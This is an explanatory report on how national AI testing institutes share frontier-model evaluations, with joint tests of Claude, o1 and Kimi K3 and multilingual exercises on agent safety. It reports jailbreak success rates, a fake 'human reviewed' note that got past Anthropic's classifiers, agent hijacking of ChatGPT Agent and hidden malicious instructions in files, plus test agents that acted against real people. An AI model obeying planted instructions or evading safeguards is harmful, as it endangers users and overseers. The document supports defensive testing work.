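# Sharing frontier AI testing among national institutes: joint tests and mutual recognition

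## Which government institutes test AI models, and what does pooling their work mean?

Several governments run technical bodies that test the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. These bodies are usually called institutes, though their official names include safety institute, security institute and AI office. The British and American governments announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes these three as technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They can test a model and publish the results, but they cannot order a company to hold it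 back. The European Union's AI Office, which opened in early 2024, also evaluates models but, unlike these three, regulates the European AI market.

Ten government institutes that test AI models belong to an international network. People in many countries use the same few models, so institutes that each test a new model from scratch repeat much of each other's work. Working together could reduce this repetition, but it is harder to say how much testing one institute could leave to another.

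### The Network and its members

The Network grew out of the AI Seoul Summit of 21 May 2024, where leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (published by the UK government, 2024). They listed possible joint steps, including sharing information about models and exchanging or jointly creating tests and data sets. They wanted to coordinate "to maximise efficiency" and stated an ambition to form a network.

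Six months later, in San Francisco, the US government hosted the first meeting of what was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members were, and still are, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) notes that Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not join, and that Kenya joined without having signed. China, which had attended the Bletchley summit, did not join either, as Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted at the time. The US institute was the network's first chair.

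In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI under either name). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* explains that the institute would focus on security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, added that its work "won't change".

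The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. In June 2025 NIST (2025) reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was turning it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still inside NIST. Lutnick wanted a place where models were checked, but he said "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

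The third name comes from an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). CAISI therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order defines the new term by the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026), so the new name does not mean that the centre now tests a different kind of system.

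NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's duties, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and running evaluations focused on cyber, biological and chemical risks. The center must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That duty will probably make it wary of any scheme in which a foreign test result could delay an American model.

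The Network dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025. At a meeting in San Diego hosted by CAISI, members confirmed the new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. British ministers described the purpose as public trust. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes CAISI's aims as technical practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Better measurement serves both purposes, which may be why members put "measurement" in the name.

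The institutes met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, just after finishing their first best-practice document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document as guidance for third-party evaluators and says that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, will get particular attention next.

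### The steps of a review

In one review that same month, two members, UK AISI and CAISI, tested how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could attack computers. Moonshot released the model on 16 July, and the institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week later.

Testers first have to obtain access. Many developers keep a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to themselves, so testing before release needs the developer's consent. Testers also ask for a version without safeguards, which ordinary customers don't get, because a refusal reveals little about what the model could have done. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, they compared it with American models whose safeguards they had disabled. Moonshot had not yet published Kimi K3's weights, and the hosting setup restricted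 the institutes to a selection of their cyber tests. Newsday (2026) reported that the US government may vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but only if the developer chooses to take part. One institute therefore cannot simply share its access with another.

Institutes also have to choose which risks to test for. INESIA, the French institute, advises evaluators with few resources to first settle which decision their work will inform, and for whom. Each government has to answer that for itself, but the British and American lists of risks overlap a good deal (cyber-attacks, biology, chemical weapons), so the two institutes could agree on one set of questions for those subjects.

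Building the tasks is the easiest step for an institute to leave to others. To test Kimi K3, the institutes used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University in which the model must turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. They also used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker needs 32 steps to get through it, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Once specialists have built such a network, any institute with a copy can test each new model on it until it becomes too easy. The main obstacle to sharing tasks is secrecy. The Canadian institute, which otherwise argues for maximum transparency, recommends withholding sensitive cyber and biological data sets because publishing them could help attackers or let the test material leak into the training of later models.

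Elicitation means using prompts, tools and a computing budget to try to bring out a model's full ability. In the network test, the budget for each attempt was 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Another institute can do this work, but whoever receives the result has to trust that it tried hard, because a low score alone doesn't show whether the model was weak or the testers made too little effort.

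Running the test is more mechanical, and any institute with access and enough computing power could do it. In ten attempts at the simulated network, Kimi K3 got all the way through once and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

Institutes can share scoring just as easily when a program can check the outcome. On ExploitBench, for example, the worst outcome is that the attacker can run any code on the target machine. Kimi K3 managed this in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models managed it in 20 on average. Scoring for written answers about biology is harder to share because it often takes someone who knows the subject.

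It is hard for a country to delegate interpreting the scores. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. They added that their simulated network has no active defenders and contains a deliberate path for the attacker. The risk to a country's hospitals depends on how well those hospitals protect themselves, which a foreign institute is badly placed to judge.

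Institutes can pool only part of their reporting. Two institutes can publish a joint text, as these two did, but each must still advise its own government, sometimes on matters it cannot share with the other.

The work that one institute could do for another is therefore mostly in the middle of a review, from building the tasks to scoring the answers. The Kimi K3 assessment does not show how much work one institute saved the other in practice, because the two described every test as joint work and did not say whose staff did what.

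### Forms of pooling, from weakest to strongest

"Cooperation" between institutes can mean anything from exchanging software to making a binding promise. Suppose institutes A and B, in two countries, both want to test an imaginary model X for cyber and biological risk. Suppose also that the tasks already exist and that each test takes one team four weeks (an invented figure). If A and B work separately, the testing takes 16 team-weeks in total.

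| Form | Definition | What happens with model X | Team-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing tools and findings | Institutes give each other tasks, software or results | A sends B its simulated network; each still runs both tests | 16 |
| Parallel testing | Two institutes test the same model, each with its own tests | A and B each run their own cyber and biology tests, then compare | 16 |
| Joint testing | Institutes plan a test together and share the running, scoring or analysis | A runs the attempts and B scores them, perhaps repeating some as a check | 8 to 16, plus planning |
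| Division of labour | Each institute covers a different model or risk, so that no work is done twice | A tests only cyber risk, B only biological risk | 8 |
| Reliance | One authority uses another's findings but keeps its own decision | A skips its biology test and uses B's report, but may still ask for more work | 12, or 8 if B does the same with A's cyber report |
| Mutual recognition | Authorities agree in advance to accept each other's results without repeating the work | Before model X exists, A and B agree that one test of each risk will count for both | 8 |

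Parallel testing takes as much work as testing separately. It provides a second opinion, which can be very valuable when the first tester may have missed something, but it doesn't free staff to test another model. Sharing tools does save labour, mostly at the earlier stage when specialists build the tasks.

Division of labour saves half the testing time in the example, but it is of little use without reliance. If A's government will not act on B's biology report, A has to run the biology test itself and loses four of the eight team-weeks saved. Under reliance, A decides case by case whether to accept a report, after seeing it. Under mutual recognition, A gives up most of that freedom in advance so that it can plan. For example, it knows in January that it will not need a biology team for model X in June. It also takes on the risk that B's results are wrong.

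### What the members have promised

The members' commitments are modest compared with these forms of pooling. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), which members adopted in San Francisco, sets out four areas of work: research, testing, guidance (for example, shared ways of interpreting tests) and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. On testing, members "plan to work towards" common best practices, which "may include" joint exercises and sharing the results of domestic tests. The statement qualifies all four areas with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The commitments extend to joint testing, and members have carried out three joint exercises, the first before the San Francisco meeting. Members did not undertake to divide up models or risks, or to rely on or recognise one another's findings.

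NIST's *FACT SHEET* on the San Francisco meeting presents the Network as a way for members to "minimize duplication of resources", which in practice requires them to divide the work and rely to some extent on each other's. However, the members founded the Network as a technical forum, with no power to approve, delay or forbid the release of a model. Where a member does have such power, as the European Union does, it comes from that member's own laws.

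Demand for the institutes' skills is growing. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that, after UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026, British technology secretary Liz Kendall said many other countries were keen to learn from the institute's work. Teaching them takes time that staff could otherwise spend testing.

Whether pooling makes up for that time depends on which staff it frees. In the example of model X, dividing the work frees a biology team at A and a cyber team at B. If the next review is delayed for lack of those people, the institutes can complete it sooner, and their review capacity, the number of models they can review to a stated standard in a year, goes up. But A's biologists may be free while the next review needs cyber specialists whom both institutes lack, or the same few experts may do the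 work whichever institute issues the report. It is therefore an open question whether dividing reviews among countries adds capacity or spreads the same experts over more reviews.

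## What happened when the US and UK institutes tested the same model before release?

On 1 April 2024, more than seven months before the Network first met, the American and British governments agreed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises their institutes' plans to develop a shared approach to testing models, including common methods and infrastructure, and to carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. The institutes would also share information as far as laws and contracts allowed, and "explore" staff exchanges.

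The U.S. Department of Commerce presented these exchanges as a way to draw on "a collective pool of expertise". An exchange can move a specialist to the institute that has fewer people with that skill, but it doesn't increase the total number of specialists. UK AISI went further, announcing the agreement as one to "share model access". The official summary contains no such promise, and the developers, who control access to unreleased models, were not parties to the memorandum.

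Neither of the two test reports that followed mentions a staff exchange. But the institutes soon went further than they had promised by jointly testing models that were not yet public.

### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Before Anthropic released an upgraded version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model on 22 October 2024, US AISI and UK AISI tested it and gave the company their first findings. Four weeks later, on 19 November, the institutes published their results in a long technical report and a short summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. They did not specify how long they had access to the model, beyond calling it "a limited period".

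Staff first tried their tests on practice tasks and checked the results by hand for faults that might have limited the model's performance. They corrected the prompts and the test environment, then ran the full set. In many tests the model worked as an agent. Software gave it a task and a list of tools, then ran each command it proposed and returned the output, until the model succeeded or ran out of steps.

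The table gives the main results from the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI. In the cyber tests, a model counted as solving a challenge if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse.

| Domain and institute | Method and number of tasks | Result for the upgraded Sonnet | Comparison | Stated limits |
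|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, US AISI | 1,166 multiple-choice questions on laboratory research from LAB-Bench, a public test | Slightly better than human experts on DNA and protein sequences, similar on reading tables, weaker on cloning, protocols and figures | Earlier Sonnet, o1-preview, GPT-4o and human experts | Covers research skills, not knowledge of weapons |
| Biology, UK AISI | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
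| Cyber, US AISI | 40 public hacking challenges (Cybench) | 32.5% | 35% for the best of earlier Sonnet, o1-preview and GPT-4o | Narrow range of tasks; difference smaller than the measurement error |
| Cyber, UK AISI | 47 hacking challenges, 15 public and 32 private | 90% of tasks for technical non-experts, 36% of tasks for apprentices | Earlier Sonnet 82% and 29%; GPT-4o 52% and 0% | One agent design; few hard tasks |
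| Software and AI development, US AISI | 9 tasks in which the model improves a machine-learning program (MLAgentBench, public) | 57%, where 0% is no improvement and 100% the best human result | 48% for the best comparison model; also GPT-4o | Self-contained tasks, less varied than an engineer's real work |
| Software and AI development, UK AISI | 14 families of tasks, some public | Software engineering 66%, machine learning 5%, general reasoning 47% | Earlier Sonnet 64%, 0% and 29%; GPT-4o 48%, 0% and 35% | Some tasks had too few attempts; some technical faults may have counted as failures |
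| Safeguards, US AISI | Four jailbreaks, three categories of harmful request from HarmBench, a public set; number of requests not given | With each jailbreak, at least half of the answers scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for helpfulness | Earlier Sonnet, with similar results for several jailbreaks | Little time to develop jailbreaks |
| Safeguards, UK AISI | The same three HarmBench categories, 46 private requests about crime, and harmful tasks for agents | The main jailbreak worked on 78% of HarmBench requests at the first try and 98% within five | Earlier Sonnet 99% at the first try | Mostly measures whether the model complied, not how good its help was |

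The 48% figure in the American software test comes from the report's summary of findings, but in the detailed results, the earlier Sonnet, the better of the two comparison models, scored 46%. US AISI did not consider the upgraded model's lead statistically significant.

The 2024 scores are out of date. In the British cyber test, every model failed three tasks rated for cybersecurity practitioners or above. By July 2026, the leading American models got through most of the simulated company network in the Kimi K3 assessment. The 2024 results are still useful as a record of how two institutes divided their work on one model.

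### OpenAI's o1

The second test followed within weeks. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, on 5 December 2024. The *o1 system card* (2024), OpenAI's account of its own safety tests, mentions that the two institutes had evaluated a version of the model but omits their results, which the institutes published on 18 December. They again described their testing time only as "a limited period".

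The comparison models now included the upgraded Sonnet from the first test. The table follows the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024).

| Domain and institute | Method and number of tasks | Result for o1 | Comparison | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, US AISI | The same 40 public challenges | 45%, including three cryptography challenges that no other model solved | Upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview 35%, earlier Sonnet 32.5%, GPT-4o 27.5% | Narrow range of tasks; rough human comparison |
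| Cyber, UK AISI | The same mix of 47 challenges | 79% of tasks for non-experts, 36% of tasks for apprentices | Upgraded Sonnet 90% and 46% | Too little time to find the most the model could do; one agent design |
| Biology, US AISI | 1,166 LAB-Bench questions, with 200 of them also in a version without answer choices | Similar to human experts on tables, weaker on the other four question sets; usually lower scores without answer choices | Upgraded and earlier Sonnet, o1-preview, GPT-4o and human experts | Unclear what the scores mean for real-world risk |
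| Biology, UK AISI | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Software and AI development, US AISI | The same 9 machine-learning tasks | 48% | 49% for the best comparison models, upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview | Self-contained tasks, less varied than real work |
| Software and AI development, UK AISI | 14 families of tasks, some public | Software engineering 50%, machine learning 2%, general reasoning 57% | Upgraded Sonnet 67% and 2% on the first two; o1-preview 58% on general reasoning | Formatting errors may have counted as failures; models may have seen public tasks in training |

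The report's summary gives o1's score on the British apprentice tasks as 46%, the same as the upgraded Sonnet's. That figure is probably an error, because the report's detailed results and the separate short summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, both give 36%.

Scores in the two tables are not directly comparable. The same upgraded Sonnet scored 57% on the American machine-learning tasks in the first report and 49% in the second, after US AISI changed the number of attempts and the limits on each attempt.

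The o1 results also need more caution because the institutes tested an early version that often made mistakes when calling tools or formatting answers. Staff adjusted their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, but warned that a version better at using tools might score higher. One British result suggests that these faults affected o1's scores. On a family of tasks with deliberately unreliable tools, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared with 73% for o1-preview, which was released three months earlier.

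The institutes did not test o1's safeguards. They gave no reason, but the version they received lacked some of the planned protections, so testing its safeguards would have revealed little about the released product.

### How much of the testing was joint?

US AISI and UK AISI called both exercises joint, but they wrote in the same reports that each institute "ran independent tests", and in the summaries they described the tests as "separate but complementary". The work is sorted below by the forms of pooling.

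| Part of the work | Who did it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Method and basic agent design | Both, in consultation | Joint testing, at the planning stage |
| Biology, both models | Both; only US AISI published | Parallel testing |
| Cyber, both models | Both, with different challenges | Parallel testing |
| Software and AI development, both models | Both, with different tasks | Parallel testing |
| General reasoning, both models | UK AISI only | An addition by one institute, with no recorded agreement to divide the work |
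| Safeguards in question-and-answer use, Claude only | Both, with some of the same requests and one identical jailbreak | Parallel testing with shared tools |
| Safeguards of agents, Claude only | UK AISI only | An addition by one institute, with no recorded agreement to divide the work |
| Interpretation and publication | Both | Joint testing, at the analysis stage |

Most of the work was therefore parallel testing. The institutes consulted each other before and after, but each ran and scored its own tests. Neither report contains a clear case of division of labour. Both institutes tested Claude in four domains and o1 in three, which made 14 sets of tests, whereas a strict division of labour would have needed seven. They published 12 of the 14.

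The institutes repeated very few individual tests, so testing the same model did not necessarily make half of the work redundant. In cybersecurity, US AISI took its challenges from professional hacking competitions, while UK AISI used a student-level competition and private tasks written by specialists.

 The clearest repetition was in the Claude safeguards test, where both institutes applied the same jailbreak to requests from the same three HarmBench categories.

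The two institutes scored answers differently when they tested the model's safeguards. UK AISI used a language model to judge, yes or no, whether each answer complied with the request, and staff checked at least 80 of the positive verdicts for each combination of model, request set and jailbreak. US AISI built a separate automatic grader with a scale from 1 to 5 and tuned it against 50 answers that staff had marked by hand. Both concluded that users could get around the safeguards, but their figures are not directly comparable. A common grader would have made them comparable and saved one institute the work of setting up its own.

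Having two sets of results was useful in the cyber tests of o1. The model beat every comparison model in the American test but scored below the upgraded Sonnet at both levels of difficulty in the British one. These results do not contradict each other, because the tasks were different and the gaps were small for the number of tasks (the margin of error on each overall American score was about eight percentage points). But the British figures alone would not have revealed o1's advantage in cryptography, and a government with only the American figures might have thought o1 was better at hacking in general.

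Most of the recorded help went from Britain to America. UK AISI gave US AISI two jailbreaks, including a private one that British staff had developed against the earlier Sonnet. US AISI used that private jailbreak on the new model with little or no change. This probably saved American specialists a lot of work, since they wrote that future tests would benefit from more time spent developing jailbreaks. US AISI also adapted its cyber and machine-learning tests to Inspect, UK AISI's testing software. Inspect had been freely available since April 2024, so US AISI could have used it without the partnership, but sharing a private jailbreak required trust. The reports include no example of a test or tool going the other way, though the institutes said they had worked together to improve their methods.

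Each institute got specialist help from its own government. In the o1 test, experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped US AISI with the cyber work, partly by reading transcripts of the model's attempts. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. UK AISI had consulted the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on its requests about crime. Two institutes that work together can therefore reach more experts than either alone, but only if those agencies let their staff work for a foreign partner.

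Working in parallel also let the institutes fit more tests into a short period of access, but it did not relieve every shortage of time and staff. In the Claude test, British cyber experts gave the model hints or corrected its steps on a few tasks it had failed, to find out how much help it needed. On one task the model found two of three weaknesses but could not exploit the hardest, even with hints. UK AISI reported no such sessions with o1 and wrote that, with more time, manual probing "would yield more insightful results". If US AISI had taken over all the biology and software testing, that would have freed other British staff, but not necessarily anyone with the skills to probe the model's cyber abilities by hand.

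### Security testing in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the two institutes shifted towards finding weaknesses that developers could fix. In April, Gray Swan (2025), an AI security company, announced that US AISI would join UK AISI as a judge in a public contest in which people tried to make AI agents misbehave. Judging entries together is fully joint testing. CAISI, the renamed US AISI, later published a paper with Gray Swan, UK AISI and several developers, using data from a large public contest of this kind.

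ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, is the best example of different institutes covering different risks. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), CAISI found two new security flaws in it and combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent. The combination worked in about half of CAISI's attempts. An attacker could have used it to control the computer systems the agent had access to in that session and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

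UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. From May to August 2025, its staff met with OpenAI about once a week and submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI gave the institute versions of the models without certain safeguards and let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor users' requests.

In OpenAI's account, each institute covered a risk in that product that the other did not. OpenAI did not say that the institutes had agreed on this apparent division of labour, or that either government relied on the other's findings. CAISI had also been evaluating the chemical and biological abilities of OpenAI's models, so the UK institute had not taken over all biological testing.

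It is harder to tell whether the work with Anthropic was joint or parallel testing. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that each institute, under its own agreement, tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Testers found, for example, that they could get past the system with a note falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the content. Another attack led Anthropic to restructure the system. But Anthropic credited the findings to "government red-teamers" (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) without saying which country they worked for. Two institutes testing the same safeguards suggests parallel testing, though they may have shared more of the work.

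CAISI (2025) wrote that it had completed its work with both companies "in partnership with" the British institute. UK AISI praised the collaboration in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, but neither institute said which of them had done what.

### No later joint report on an unreleased model

The US and UK institutes appear to have published no joint report on an unreleased model since o1. UK AISI's publication list, which runs to late October 2026, includes its own reports on the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 and on the behaviour of GPT-6 Astra in simulated attacks. The American centre, CAISI, has also reported alone, for example on Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from Moonshot AI.

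The only later joint report on a model is the Kimi K3 assessment of July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI carried it out after the model's release, so it was not a pre-deployment test, but it matches the joint test on a publicly accessible model that the two governments promised in 2024. It did not replace national testing, since UK AISI said that same month that it intended to run its own cyber tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were available.

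Neither institute has publicly explained why the joint pre-deployment reports stopped, and the nearest explanation comes from the developers. OpenAI wrote that continuing work can "yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations", and Anthropic argued that testers find more complex weaknesses once they know a system well. This is plausible, and the number of flaws found in 2025 supports it. It also suits the developers, who can fix a flaw before they or the institutes describe it in public. But it explains only why the institutes changed how they work, because they could still publish jointly when they release a model's scores.

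Events in the second half of 2026 came too late to explain a gap that began in early 2025. In August 2026 UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents in one of them acted against real people. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The US request in September 2026 to hold models back from the UK is a more direct threat to joint pre-deployment testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, describe Britain's early access as "under threat" and note that it rests on the developers' goodwill. The institutes had not broken off relations. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published that October, still named the American centre, by then called CAISSI, as a partner.

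## What did the Network's joint exercises do, and who did the work?

The Network's members have tested models together three times, in autumn 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Each time they mainly wanted to learn how to run a test together, and the models' scores mattered less. The exercises are still the best public record of what each institute does when up to ten of them share the work.

| | Autumn 2024 (pilot) | February 2025 | July 2025 |
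|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models for fraud and leaks, two for cyber |
| Tests | School maths, reading comprehension, exam questions | Safeguards against five kinds of harm; hacking tasks | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information by AI agents; hacking tasks |
| Languages | 14, in one test | 10 for safeguards | 9 for fraud and leaks |
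| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore, United Kingdom |
| Other members | Unnamed members gave "input" | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, United States | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
| Institutes recorded as running models | 3 | 4 | 6 |

### The pilot of autumn 2024

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that all three ran the same two public tests. GSM8K consists of school-level maths problems. SQuAD 2.0 asks questions about short texts, some of which do not contain the answer, to check whether the model makes one up. The members acknowledged that both tests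 were probably too easy for current models, but they only wanted to practise testing together.

Even on school maths, the first scores ranged from 89.9% in Singapore to 96.4% in the US, with the UK at 94.8%. Experts from the three institutes met every week, exchanged code and read the model's answers. They found that their programs extracted the final answer differently and cut off the model's reasoning at different lengths. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. On the reading test, the US measured 82.7 out of 100, Singapore 77.5 and the UK 73.3. American staff had let the model reason step by step and put more work into their prompts.

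Three institutes did the same work and then spent more time finding out why their results differed. This was useful preparation for later tests, but it didn't save anyone work.

Only the US ran the third test, MMMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 14 languages. Llama did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The US team had given the model worked examples only in English, even for questions in other languages. Members noted that working with native speakers could make such tests more balanced.

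### Safeguards in ten languages, February 2025

The second exercise relied on native speakers from the start. It mainly tested whether safeguards that hold in English also hold in other languages. Members presented a summary in Paris in February 2025, and Vij, Chua and colleagues published a fuller paper, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the following January.

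The institutes started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. They translated these, sometimes only in part, into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, which produced more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore then used its own testing software, Moonshot, to run the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning relevant and of no help in causing harm. Reviewers at the participating institutes checked these verdicts and overrode any they disagreed with, each institute covering one to three languages. Australia and Japan also reran the Mandarin and Japanese tests to check whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

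On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Vij and colleagues did not say which model was which. Scores in most languages were slightly lower than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15% of the English score. The models were weakest against jailbreaks, where at least one of them gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Unexpectedly, both models did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages.

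The scorer and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). The most common disagreement was over answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help, which the scorer passed because of the warning. French reviewers also found that the scorer had recorded a success when a model told to keep the password "Delta012" secret refused to reveal it but added that the password was not "Delta012".

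Canadian staff found problems that a translation agency might have missed. They reviewed the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where one prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's poetry turned out to be harmless because his copyright had expired in 2016. In Farsi, the scorer usually missed refusals that came after the start of the answer, but the models tended to explain first and refuse later. The Canadian team suggested that an outright refusal can seem impolite to Farsi speakers.

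Translation took a lot of work. The Canadian team began with machine translation, which kept confusing Cantonese with Mandarin, so a native speaker had to correct it heavily. The models also struggled with Cantonese. One answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42% entirely in Mandarin. The results are less certain than their decimal places suggest, because each language was tested in a single run and most had few reviewers.

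The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a separate cyber strand, which the UK led. British staff tested Mistral Large on the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench, which US AISI had used on Claude and o1, and on 13,000 prompts from a benchmark that France had developed for internal use. They ran each challenge and prompt ten times, making 800 attempts on Cybench (in two languages) and 130,000 on the French benchmark. Japan and South Korea supplied translations, and several members helped to analyse the records. The summary contains no cyber scores, but it reports that members saved time comparing results, relative to the pilot, because they had agreed on prompts and software beforehand.

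### AI agents, July 2025

All nine members other than the United States took part in the third exercise, which they called the Network's largest so far. They published the results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) gives the full account.

Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Its staff gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools, such as a program that imitates a search on GitHub. Some tasks were openly harmful. Others were harmless but led the model to a file or web page containing a malicious instruction. A third group was harmless but easy to carry out carelessly, for instance by sending private information to someone with the same name as the intended recipient. The tests produced about 2,800 records for human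 reviewers to label.

The larger model passed an average of 46% of the tasks, ranging from 33% to 57% by language, and the smaller one passed 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. These rates are hard to interpret because a model could fail either by doing harm or by being unable to finish a harmless task. In English, the agent couldn't complete about 30% of the harmless tasks. The French institute therefore recommended separate pass rates for each kind of task, and the Korean institute recommended a separate rate for refusals.

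The Canadian team found that poor ability could also make a model look safe to a tester who looked only at the scores. The agents resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English, but the reviewers suspected that the agents were just worse at following those instructions in Farsi. The agents often completed a harmful task in English but got stuck halfway in Farsi because they couldn't operate the translated tools. The reviewers expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved.

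Translation was harder than in February because the institutes had to translate about 1,000 tools as well as 1,200 tasks. If someone translated a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail. Staff had to decide which parts of the code to translate, based on what programmers in each country would write in their own language. They could not test every translated function.

Two automated scorers did worse than the single scorer used in February, though the tasks were different. One disagreed with the human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. When one task required an agent to move money from stolen accounts, both scorers classed the request as harmless.

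Other members added tests of their own. France contributed 13 tasks from an existing benchmark, tried a different prompt for the scorer and ran the test on another model, which it hosted itself. South Korea varied the models' size and the randomness of their answers. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's labels for the English tasks.

In the cyber strand, which the UK led, members shared the testing more evenly. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the tests. The others were the UK and Australia. All three first ran the same tests on two open models to check that their set-ups matched, and then each varied different settings. Canada, Kenya and South Korea joined them for the analysis, which the members divided to save effort.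 The US took no part, but the institutes used CAISI's version of Cybench.

With the standard prompt, the two models succeeded in 67.5% and 56.5% of attempts at Intercode, a set of 79 easier hacking tasks, but only 10.5% and 8.2% at Cybench. Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference. Some failures were the testers' fault. One task named a file that did not exist, which spoiled four of ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of faulty tools or missing files in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Seah and colleagues thought these faults may have lowered the scores, though more capable models could probably have worked around them.

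### What tests of public models leave out

All the models that the members named were already public. The two in the last cyber strand were also openly released, and only one of the models that the members tested in July had closed weights. Seah and colleagues did not name that model, but nothing in their paper suggests that it was unreleased.

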